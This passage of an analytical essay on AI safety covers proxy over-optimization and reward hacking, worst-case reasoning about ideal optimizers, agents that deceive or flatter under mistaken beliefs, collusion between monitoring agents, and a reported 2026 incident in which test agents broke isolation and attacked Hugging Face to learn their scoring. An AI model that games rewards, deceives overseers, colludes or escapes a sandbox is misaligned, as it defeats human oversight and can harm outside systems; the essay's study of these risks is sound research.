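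Replying to the critique, a member of Hägele's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team then revised its blog post. It now calls the measure "error incoherence", describes its relationship with model size as inconsistent, and presents the result about long tasks as its most robust finding. The member stood by the paper's larger argument that developers work hard to reduce total error but not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so that division could still help predict what the remaining failures will be like.

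This seems a fair defence of measuring the variance share, but the argument about dangerous systems is weak. The team member argued that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would fail consistently, which would count as bias. That is true only if its goal affects the answers the researchers score. A system that behaves well in tests and waits for a better opportunity would show little bias or variance.

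A second critic accepts that long reasoning and a high variance share go together but doubts the explanation. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't fully remove the question's influence. A short argument may make only one of the four options look plausible, while longer arguments could be found for all of them. Long attempts would then give more varied answers because of how the question is built, whichever model answered it. If so, the finding might still help predict where models will be erratic, but it would not show that longer reasoning makes them so.

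Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, which led other readers to think the finding trivial, but more mistakes do not imply a higher variance share. Suppose that at each step an agent drifts 0.01 in one direction and also makes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that these errors add up. The variance share is 99% after one step, 50% after 100 steps and 9% after 1,000 steps, because the random errors partly cancel while the drift accumulates. The tasks in the study evidently did not work like this, since the share rose with length, but the calculation is a reason not to assume that it will keep rising on much longer tasks.

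The third critic argues that the measure counts several different failures as one. An agent may read a safety warning early in a long task and lose track of it later. It may never look for information it could have got by asking one question. Or it may know all the relevant facts and still choose badly, because its training gave it the wrong values for that situation. The critic expects the first kind to be the most common and to explain why errors vary more on longer tasks. To test this, researchers could repeat the warning just before the decision and see which failures disappear. They could then give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Any failures left after both changes would probably reflect the agent's values.

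These kinds of failure also do not correspond to bias and variance. Forgetting a warning produces bias if it happens on every attempt and high variance if it happens on half of them. An agent with conflicting values may resolve the conflict differently each time, so a problem with its values would show up as variance. A high share of variance in a system's errors therefore does not rule out bad values, and a low share does not show that the system has a goal.

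## Optimizing an imperfect measure: mild, strong and unlimited

An AI system can be consistent and well informed and still do harm if its developers trained it on the wrong measure. Developers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as clicks for enjoyment. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The ideal agent here pushes the proxy as high as possible. Real systems stop short of that, so we need to know whether the effects of maximizing a proxy help us predict the effects of optimizing it less.

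### What the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources. They prove that if the robot settles at its best possible score, every attribute missing from its goal is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

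The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's goal.

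Suppose that the platform starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can go below zero, and that the system trades one pair for the other while keeping the two attributes in each pair equal. The proxy starts at 2 and the total value at 16. As the proxy rises to 10, the total rises to its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. The total then falls, returning to 16 when the proxy reaches 14 and ending at 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. A system that stops about 1% short of the highest possible proxy score therefore leaves the designers no worse off than they were at the start, while a perfect optimizer leaves them worse off.

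Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute we value eventually pushes total value below any given level, if two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, roughly, any large enough change to the world must either need more resources than we have or have a terrible result. The second condition holds, for example, when each attribute adds to value and uses resources independently of the others, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

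In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth thinks the theorem's result depends mostly on the proviso. In his example, the total value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, the total is 6. If y can't go below 0, a perfect optimizer ends with x at about 4.25 and a total of 4.25. If y can fall to −100, x ends at about 4.32 and the total is about −96, so y falls by 100 to raise x by the last 0.07. The theorem implies that the outcome would be disastrous if y could fall that far, but it doesn't establish whether y can. If we instead start from x = 2 and y = 2, with a total of 4, and y can't go below 0, unlimited optimization raises the total to about 4.25.

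Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, though proxies can fail under such measures too. He suggests asking instead whether some omitted attribute matters so much that every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, unlimited optimization leaves us worse off than doing nothing. This condition is easier to judge than the original, and in his example it holds when the start is at 3 but not when it is at 2. Like the original theorem, it concerns only the long run. Neth points out that we can't say how soon things go wrong without further assumptions about the optimizer's path.

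### Repairing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three fixes. The simplest requires the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is safe but can achieve very little. The recommender system above would have to stay in its starting state, because it has no spare resources and couldn't take any from diversity or well-being.

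Another repair is for the person to keep updating the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. This works if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react.

Combining the two ideas leads to the best state. At each stage, the proxy contains the attributes that add the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. In the recommender example, the system could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. It could then do the same with well-being and engagement, raising the total to 20.

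Neth answers that someone who could measure every attribute, and how much each adds to the total, would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of optimizing until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. People following this rule need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but the AI system must let them switch it off.

### True value plus error

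A proxy can include everything that matters and still contain errors. Suppose a program scores answers to a question, and each score is the answer's true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Half of the variance in scores then comes from true value, so an answer that scores t has an expected true value of t/2. Choosing an answer with a higher score always raises the expected true value, but only by half the increase in score.

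The table compares this with two other kinds of error that have the same mean and variance. A distribution's tail describes how quickly extreme values become rare. An exponential tail (here a Laplace distribution) shrinks by a constant factor with each further step. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and here the probability of an error at x is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)².

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Exponential tail | Heavy tail |
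|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Up to a score of 3, the kind of error hardly matters, and heavy-tailed error even looks slightly better than normal error. Above 3, the true value keeps rising with normal error, levels off with exponential tails, and falls back towards its average of zero with heavy tails. When the true value and the error are both normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from each contributing 5, because either one alone almost never reaches 10. A heavy-tailed error can reach 10 alone fairly easily, so it is the most likely explanation for such a score. Heavy-tailed error also makes scores of 10 or more much more common, at about one in 4,500 answers instead of one in a trillion.

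In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both outcomes for selecting answers that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value returns to its average if the error's tail is heavy and much heavier than the true value's. It grows without limit if the error and the true value are independent, the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, and the true value has no upper bound.

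### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers of language models often limit the damage from errors in the reward by penalizing the system for moving away from its starting policy. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help if the error has a heavy tail, because a system can then get an enormous average score while staying arbitrarily close to that policy.

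For example, suppose the score has the heavy-tailed error from the table, and a system learns to give an answer scoring above 10,000 once in a thousand times but otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15, its average true value stays near zero, and the KL divergence is only about 0.02. If it instead gives an answer scoring above 10 million once in a million times, the average score rises just as much and the divergence falls to about 0.00004. With normal error, the average score can rise by at most about 0.3 at a divergence of 0.02, and half of that rise is true value.

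Kwa and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a forecast. Training might never find such a policy, and they think it more likely that the score and the distance would both grow, possibly along with true value. A bounded reward would prevent the problem but might create another. For example, profits from trading shares have heavy tails, and a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

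Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose measuring distance with Rényi divergence instead. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the increase itself and then takes the logarithm, so it counts a huge increase in a very rare answer much more heavily. In the example above, it is about 15 for the system with the one-in-a-thousand trick and 22 for the one-in-a-million version. They prove that limiting it also limits the reward under heavy tails. In their experiments, limiting it kept the proxy closer to a stand-in for the true reward than a KL penalty did. They created the heavy tails themselves, or attacked the reward model with sequences of tokens, so the experiments don't show how common heavy tails are in practice.

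### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the earliest careful measurements of over-optimization, the stage at which raising a proxy further starts to lower true value. Because human ratings are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human raters. Smaller reward models were trained on its judgements and served as proxies. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

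Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gains and β how quickly they erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

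Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimization against them could go further before it did harm. The size of the language model being optimized mattered much less. A more capable model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues warned that this might change with systems capable of manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

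The example with normal errors can't explain these results, since it predicts that true value never falls. Heavy tails could, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them when they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary text were roughly normal, though one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would raise a system's average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These tests measured scores, not errors, and a thin-tailed score only suggests that the error is thin-tailed too.

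The more likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers in its training data but not of very long ones. Kwa and colleagues show that such dependence can matter even if all the tails are thin and the error averages zero at every level of true value. Suppose that only mediocre answers, with a true value between −1 and 1, have any error. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so stronger selection stops finding excellent answers.

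*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. They prove that if true rewards are normally distributed, a system that learns about them from M comparisons and has a KL budget of K can gain at most about √(2 min(K, log M)) standard deviations. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the human, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted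 form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. By this rule, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest achievable gain by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit that no method can exceed, but it doesn't predict how far a system will fall if it keeps optimizing the proxy beyond that point. It also assumes that true rewards are normally distributed. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of the error tails of the reward models that companies have used since 2025, so we can't tell which column of the table above applies to them.

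### Where the turning point lies

The unlimited case shows what is at risk. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, that is whatever the goal omits, and in the selection example, the link between high scores and true value. The unlimited case also shows that no amount of optimization is safe for every proxy. Whether or not it is prudent to plan for an unlimited optimizer, developers need to know how much optimization is safe for a particular proxy, and the unlimited case doesn't show that.

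Gao's best-of-n curve shows how large this gap can be. Suppose two proxies have an α of 1, but one has a β of 0.1 and the other has a β of 0.2. Unlimited optimization is disastrous for both, since both curves eventually fall without limit. But if the curve holds that far, more optimization starts to make the results worse when we choose the best of about 1,400 answers with the larger β, and the best of about 200 billion with the smaller. No one is likely to generate 200 billion answers to one question, so for most purposes only the proxy with the smaller β is safe.

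Developers can't find the turning point by watching the proxy either. In the recommender example, the proxy keeps rising from 2 to 14 while the total value goes up and then down. Developers need a separate check on true value, such as careful human review of a sample of answers at several stages of training. Gao and colleagues could find the turning point because their "human" was a program they could consult as often as they liked.

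## Ideal optimizers as a worst case

Someone who expects no AI system ever to resemble the ideal optimizer might still want to plan for one. Engineers design bridges to carry lorries parked nose to tail in every lane, which may never happen, because a bridge that can carry that load can also carry ordinary traffic. An ideal agent can do whatever a weaker agent can, so a design that stops an ideal agent from causing harm should stop every weaker agent too. The ideal agent then serves as an upper limit on harm, whether or not it predicts what any real system will do.

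### Looking for the rare failure

The argument comes from computer security. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a security expert imagines a program that accepts one-kilobyte inputs. About 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs are possible, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, none of the bad ones will turn up before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to find one. The expert adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the search, because any process that selects strongly for some result can push a program into states its makers never imagined. An AI agent that searches hard for a high score could therefore exploit a flaw that random testing would never reveal.

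The dialogue's main advice is to make safety depend on fewer assumptions. A cautious programmer might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the disk, or even use seven keys hidden in seven places. If a thief had an independent 1% chance of finding each key, he would find all seven about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. But if he has a 0.1% chance of finding a bug that lets him read the whole disk, he gets all seven at least once in a thousand attempts on average. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still can't log in, so safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

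Yudkowsky applied this thinking to AI in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which he and others last edited in 2016. Suppose an AI system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something terrible, he thinks programmers should treat this as a bug, even if the system will never have such power. If NASA learned that a rare alignment of planets would crash a rocket's software, its engineers would fix it, even if the next alignment was a century away.

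The test favours a system that pauses itself until someone approves each new ability over one that programmers must pause when they notice sudden gains. The second design works only if the gains are slow enough for programmers to react. Yudkowsky also prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones. Suppose programmers know of 100 plans, 10 of which are harmful, and the system later discovers 1,000 more, of which 1% are harmful. A list forbidding the 10 known harmful plans would let the 10 new ones through, but a list permitting only the 90 known safe plans would block them. Barriers such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals are a secondary precaution in case the design fails.

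### Several reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks people confuse several reasons for planning around the worst case. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, he distinguishes a system that works against us from a process that happens to produce bad results. A misaligned AI may look for ways around our checks. Training may produce such an AI without aiming to, simply because misaligned systems are common among those it could find.

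Worst-case thinking is right about testing but too pessimistic about training, so a partial fix can be worth much more in training than in testing. Suppose training picks at random from a set of possible models, 10% of which are dangerous, and each dangerous model knows 100 ways to get through testing. If developers block 99 of those ways, the chance of ending up with a dangerous model is still 10%, because every dangerous model uses the remaining one. If they instead change training so that it can no longer produce 99% of the dangerous models, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

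Another reason to assume the worst case is that a solution to a hard version of a problem also solves the easier ones. Cryptographers assume that someone intercepts every message, although this is rarely true, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody does. This is advice on how to do research, and it implies nothing about how likely the worst case is.

People may also want to work where they can make the most difference. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as researchers make progress, a little extra progress raises that chance about 25 times as much when it stands at 50% as when it stands at 1% or 99%. Shlegeris points out that this gives people who think success is likely a reason to focus on scenarios worse than they expect, and people who think failure is likely a reason to focus on better ones. By this reasoning, an opponent so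 powerful that we would almost certainly lose is a poor problem to work on.

### What an agent can do and what it will do

Many safety measures leave an agent able to do harm but give it no reason to. Under these measures, a flawed agent can be more dangerous than an ideal one.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that choose the best action according to their beliefs, which may be wrong. In their example, an agent gets 10 points for acting honestly, 100 for deceiving someone successfully, and −100 for trying to deceive someone and getting caught. Honesty and deception are equally good when the chance of getting caught is 0.45. If the chance is really 0.6, deception is worth −20 on average, so a correctly informed agent is honest. An agent that cannot believe the chance is above 0.1 thinks deception is worth at least 80 on average. Getting caught raises its estimate,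 but never beyond 0.1, so it keeps deceiving.

The table shows what three agents end up doing at two levels of risk.

| Agent's belief about getting caught | True chance 0.6 | True chance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Honest | Deceives |
| Never above 0.1 | Deceives | Deceives |
| Never below 0.9 | Honest | Honest |

Correct beliefs can make an agent either safer or more dangerous. When the true chance is 0.6, the overconfident agent does harm that the correctly informed one avoids. When it is 0.2, the correctly informed agent deceives, and the pessimistic one is honest only because it is mistaken.

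Xu and colleagues also describe an agent that learns whether to flatter its users. Suppose users approve of 80% of its honest answers and 60% of its flattering ones, so a correctly informed agent would be honest. But this agent assumes the two rates add up to 100%. If it starts by flattering, it sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get 40%, and goes on flattering. If it starts by being honest, it sees 80% approval and stays honest. If the true rates are 40% for honesty and 30% for flattery, it never settles. When it flatters, it sees 30% approval, concludes that honesty would get 70%, and switches. It then sees 40% approval, concludes that flattery would get 60%, and switches back.

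To test their predictions, Xu and colleagues had language models from six families play such games for 50 rounds, with the results of the last 10 rounds in view. In the deception game, models prompted to think that detection was unlikely deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Models prompted to think that it was likely almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what an agent is able to believe, because changing the real risk may have no effect. The researchers supplied the beliefs, so the experiment shows that the models followed a stated belief against the evidence, but not that training produces agents with such beliefs. A safeguard that depends on an agent overestimating the risk could also fail as the agent gets better at estimating it.

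Suppose a company relies on catching 60% of deceptions and penalizing them. With the payoffs above, this deters an ideal agent but not the overconfident one. If the company instead makes sure that deception can't achieve anything harmful, it is protected against both agents. So the worst-case argument works for measures that remove an agent's ability to do harm, but not for measures that remove only its incentive to do harm.

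The same problem can arise when developers use AI agents to check each other. If two agents have 100 chances to report each other's misconduct, with payoffs like those in Neyman's prisoner's dilemma, ideal agents will report each other every time, but agents that can't count to 100 may both stay silent. A developer who tested this plan only against ideal agents would wrongly conclude that it prevents collusion.

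An erratic agent, like the ones Hägele and colleagues studied, may also do harm that serves no goal, such as deleting the wrong file, which an ideal agent with the same instructions would never do.

A defender of the argument can choose a harsher worst case, an ideal agent that tries to do as much harm as possible. No flawed agent can do more harm, whatever it believes. But hardly any design that lets the agent do useful work will be safe against it.

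### When the test is too hard

If every design fails a test, we can't use that test to choose between them. Even a password hash is not safe against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who can hash every possible password until one matches. Suppose the passwords are random strings of the 94 characters on a standard keyboard, and a thief can try ten billion a second. He needs about a week to try every 8-character password and about 10²² years to try every 20-character one. An unlimited attacker finds either at once, so if we plan only for him, we have no reason to choose the longer password.

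The omnipotence test avoids part of this problem because it concerns what the AI is trying to do. An AI that isn't looking for ways to cause harm doesn't need an unbreakable barrier around it. But developers would have to verify this, including for situations they can't test. In the Arbital discussion, one participant thought it "pretty ambitious" to require that a system stay safe even if one part became omniscient while the others did not. He argued that we can say fairly precisely how large a gap between the parts would be safe. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead and then limit that part or suspend itself.

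Worst-case analysis can also rank designs in the wrong order. George Dantzig's 1947 simplex method finds the best plan, such as how much of each product a factory should make, under a set of limits, such as the materials it has. It moves from one corner of the set of possible plans to a better one until it can't find a better one. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the standard version visits every corner. With 50 products, there are about 10¹⁵ corners, and visiting them all at a million a second would take 36 years. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another method, the ellipsoid method, never gets this slow. But the simplex method is usually much faster on practical problems, and the ellipsoid method never replaced it.

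Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001. They proved that if every number in a problem changes by a small random amount, the average number of steps for a version of the simplex method grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The slow cases are so isolated that a slight disturbance usually removes them. This is reassuring as long as the disturbance is random, but someone who could adjust the numbers afterwards could bring the slow case back.

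The right kind of analysis for an AI system therefore depends on Shlegeris's distinction. If a bad result requires an unlucky combination of details in training, a small random change will usually prevent it, and worst-case analysis exaggerates the danger. If the AI itself is looking for such a combination, a random change offers little protection.

In a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the ideal optimizer sets too high a standard for the AI systems we need. He accepts that if an AI pursued even slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force, the result would be nearly worthless to humans. But he thinks developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that this aim tolerates more error. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which can be reliable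 enough for everyday use even though they make odd mistakes on pictures designed to fool them. Similarly, an AI's motives have to produce good behaviour only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable situation.

Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals may find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out, and that an AI might fake good behaviour in training. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives. His comparison is strongest where nobody is searching for failures. But people search for inputs that make AI systems misbehave, and a capable AI with the wrong goals might search for exceptions to its own rules. Such searches could make a failure that occurs once in a trillion ordinary requests much more common.

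In *More Is Different for AI*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt writes that most discussions of how AI systems could fail start from either existing systems or humans. He adds thought experiments, including those about ideal optimizers, as a third starting point, and thinks each of the three has its own weaknesses. He gives evidence from current systems about twice as much weight as thought experiments, and considers it indefensible to give either five times as much weight as the other. On this approach, failing against an ideal optimizer counts against a design, but other evidence can outweigh that failure.

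### Perfect attackers and perfect defences

Cryptographers usually choose a worst case that some designs can withstand. The one-time pad keeps a message secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it needs a random key as long as the message, shared in advance and never reused. For most purposes, cryptographers therefore allow the attacker any strategy but only a feasible amount of computation. Assuming an attacker stronger than any real one is conservative, because a system that is safe against him is also safe against real attackers, although designers may use more resources than they need to.

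Cryptographers also idealize the defence. Many security proofs replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary public device that gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer to repeated questions. Designers prove that a scheme is secure with this device and then replace the device with a real hash function. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that this last step can fail completely, by constructing signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place.

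A simplified version of their idea starts with a secure scheme for signing messages and adds a rule that the signer reveals the secret key if the message is a program whose outputs match the oracle's on a long list of inputs. With a random oracle, this rule is harmless. If the program can have at most 80,000 bits and the signer compares 80,128 bits of output, the chance that any such program matches a random function is less than one in 10³⁸. But a real hash function is a short public program, so an attacker can send its code as the message and receive the key.

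Nobody would put such a rule in a real system, and cryptographers still rely on random-oracle proofs because most schemes designed this way have held up. But the example shows that a proof about an idealized defence doesn't guarantee the same security for a real one.

Arguments about AI use ideal agents both as attackers and as part of the defence. An ideal agent that is trying to do harm is like the all-powerful attacker. The perfectly rational human in the off-switch game is part of the defence, and the robot learned to bypass her when she made mistakes. An AI's own rationality can also be part of the defence. A company that deters deception with penalties relies on the AI to correctly estimate its chance of getting caught, so modelling the AI as perfectly rational makes the company's plan look safer than it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, idealizes how strongly an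 imperfect proxy is optimized, so it errs on the side of caution.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks offers a rough comparison with these arguments. An independent investigation published the following month by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that hundreds had joined the attack while many others had not. According to METR, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test scored them, more than to steal the answers.

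On one reading, worst-case thinking would lead us to expect this. The test depended on the agents staying isolated, and they found a way out. They didn't need to be given a hostile goal, because an interest in their scores was enough. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky warned against relying on an assumption like isolation when something is searching for ways around it. Someone applying the omnipotence test beforehand would have asked what the agents would do if they could reach real systems, instead of how likely they were to reach them.

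On the other reading, the agents behaved unlike ideal optimizers. Ideal agents with the same goal and information would agree on whether the attack was worthwhile. According to Levine, the agents adopted a goal from another agent, whereas an ideal agent does not adopt a new goal because of a message. The attack was also discovered within days, which an agent that cared about avoiding detection would have tried to prevent. These agents may be more like those of Xu and colleagues, which do harm because they misjudge the consequences.

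The published findings don't settle which reading is better. If the agents valued only their scores on that test, later discovery did them no harm by their own standards, and the attack may have been a good choice. To decide between the readings, investigators would need to know whether the attack improved the agents' expected scores, given what the agents knew at the time, and whether the agents that stayed out had different information. The worst-case argument also deserves little credit for the prediction, since it is a reason to distrust every barrier that might fail, including the many that hold.

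The two readings suggest different precautions. If the agents were competently searching for a better score, developers need tests that remain harmless when isolation fails and a scoring method that gives agents nothing to gain from an attack. If the agents misjudged what they were doing, telling them clearly which systems are real and which actions are off limits would also help. A confused agent might follow such a warning, though an ideal agent that cared only about its score would ignore it.
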